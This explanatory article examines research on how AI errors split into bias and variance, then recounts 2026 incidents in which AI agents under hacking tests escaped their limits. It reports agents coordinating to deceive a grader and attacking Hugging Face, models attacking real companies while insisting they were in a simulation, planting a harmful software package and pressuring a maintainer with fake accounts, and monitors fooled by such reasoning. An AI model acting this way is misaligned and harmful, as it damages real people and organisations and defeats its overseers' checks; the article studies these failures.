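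Averaging several answers also helped. Averaging nine answers from the second model in the example above would reduce its variance from 9 to 1, but the model that always answers 13 would gain nothing. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

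### Whether inconsistent means harmless

Critics of the study have pointed out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large or dangerous the errors are. If a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 0.01 and its variance from 1 to 0.09, its total error falls from 5 to 0.1, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 90%. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0%.

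Hägele and colleagues answer that they chose a ratio to study what errors look like separately from how often they occur. The mix of errors does matter to the argument about power-seeking. A model whose mistakes go in a different direction each time is less likely to work against people in the same way from one run to the next, or in the same way as its copies. But that is reassuring only if a single bad run can't do much damage.

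Another criticism is that harder questions may explain the trend. Models reason longer about hard questions and also make more careless mistakes on them, so variance would rise with length even if the reasoning itself did no harm. Hägele and colleagues anticipated this and split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

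This comparison rules out the simplest version of the criticism, since both halves contain the same questions. But it doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. Some questions may have only one wrong answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can, so long answers would vary more whichever model wrote them. A model may also write more on attempts where its uncertainty is high. Most models became slightly more consistent when the researchers gave them larger reasoning budgets, which supports this second explanation. Long reasoning in these tests may therefore be mainly a symptom of difficulty, as it may have been for R1 in the counting task.

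It is also doubtful whether bias in these tests has much to do with wrong goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the chemistry, which is different from having a wrong goal. A model with a hidden goal might answer every such question correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a known right answer, which limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals. They also warn that models may consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers trained into them.

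### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. These incidents show how models behave over many hours of reasoning and acting, which short questions can't do.

The largest one happened in July. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

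Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without using the flaw, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject the result, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the grading worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check of the agents' records, and the agents could have passed by handing in the data they already had.

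The agents planned a great deal. They divided up the work, handed notes to successors and ran experiments that no single agent could have run. One agent considered a risky trick that might have helped it pass, but dropped the idea after estimating that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%.

The agents took much less care over whether attacking Hugging Face would help. METR found that they often had no clear account of how it would help and just hoped to find something useful. METR had AI models sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and an agent could have more than one reason. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in shared equipment or passwords, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful. METR didn't check these figures in detail.

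The agents' behaviour partly fits the thesis of instrumental convergence. They had different tasks, but many of them wanted the same passwords, computers and internet access, often without a plan for using them, much like an agent with a rule that machines are worth having. The thesis fits their attitude to survival less well, since an agent that cares about its peers' success doesn't always need to survive to get what it wants. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own run or ruin their chance of success, because the results would help the others.

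The incident also doesn't look like a set of unrelated accidents. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Hägele and colleagues would expect mistakes to vary in runs this long, but in their experiments each answer was independent of the others, while these agents read one another's messages. Agents that follow one another can all make the same mistake, so their mistakes may not cancel out when averaged, as independent mistakes tend to.

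Lack of moral reflection doesn't explain the attack either. Agents often wrote that it was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person. Most agents that raised such doubts carried on. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

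### Models that misjudged what was real

In September, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems. The models were looking for a hidden piece of data in a practice network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it to them. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, each involving a different model.

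Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The company shared its name with the fictional target in the exercise, so the model assumed it was allowed to attack the company and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy, although most of the evidence suggested the internet was real. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack it was carrying out. This may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

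Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It put a harmful package in a public software library used by programmers worldwide, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that this was a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

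Anthropic found two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it accepted what the models wrote about being in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' accounts.

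A related incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

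These runs show a weakness in judging danger by error-incoherence. Suppose we treat them as repeated attempts at one task and score each run 1 if the model overstepped the limits and 0 if it didn't, so that the right score is always 0. The average score is 9/43, or about 0.21, so the squared bias is about 0.04 and the variance about 0.17. Error-incoherence is then 79%, which reflects how inconsistent the failures were from one run to the next. It misses that within the worst run the model took several connected steps towards a single end.

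The institute's researchers then recreated the test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Claude Mythos 5.

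### Too much planning or too little?

The agent that took a hospital's machines may have been careless, or it may have cared too little about the harm. Telling it who needed the machines would show which. Anthropic's reruns come close to this test, and its models reacted differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 was mostly careless. It planned a long attack but hardly considered whether it had permission. It was much less likely to attack when there were clues that it didn't have permission, so a short check at the right moment might have prevented the harm.

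The research model did check at length, but it misread the results. With further thought, it eventually corrected the mistake in the original run but usually failed to in the reruns, so more deliberation would have been an unreliable remedy.

Claude Mythos 5 is harder to call careless, because more signs that its surroundings were real led it to acknowledge more possible harm without changing what it did. The institute's finding supports this, since a model that can say when asked that an attack would harm real people doesn't need a long calculation to work this out. Either the model doesn't consider the harm while doing its task, or it does and finds a reason to continue. More thought about the harm would help in the first case, but in the second, longer thinking could give the model more time to find excuses.

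An experiment by Anthropic supports the second explanation. The company showed new copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of commands that the model had run earlier, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The new copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system. Something about the long session had distorted the model's judgement, although the comparison doesn't show whether this was the length of its reasoning, its commitment to the task or being told that it had no internet access.

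OpenAI's agents planned too much when they put days of work into deceiving a grader without establishing that it existed, and too little when they joined the attack without working out what they would gain. A better estimate of the attack's value might have kept many of them out of it. It would not have helped if the attack had been useful, since knowing that it was out of bounds stopped very few of them.

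The models' behaviour therefore depended less on how much they thought than on what they thought about and how much weight they gave to the answer. Results from newer models support this view. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement, and found that more training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real system.

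Long written reasoning can mislead a supervisor as well as the model that writes it. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The programs caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The new copies of the model, which saw only the results of its commands, were harder to mislead. A developer might therefore do better to have a second model judge each risky step from the evidence, without reading the first model's reasons for it.
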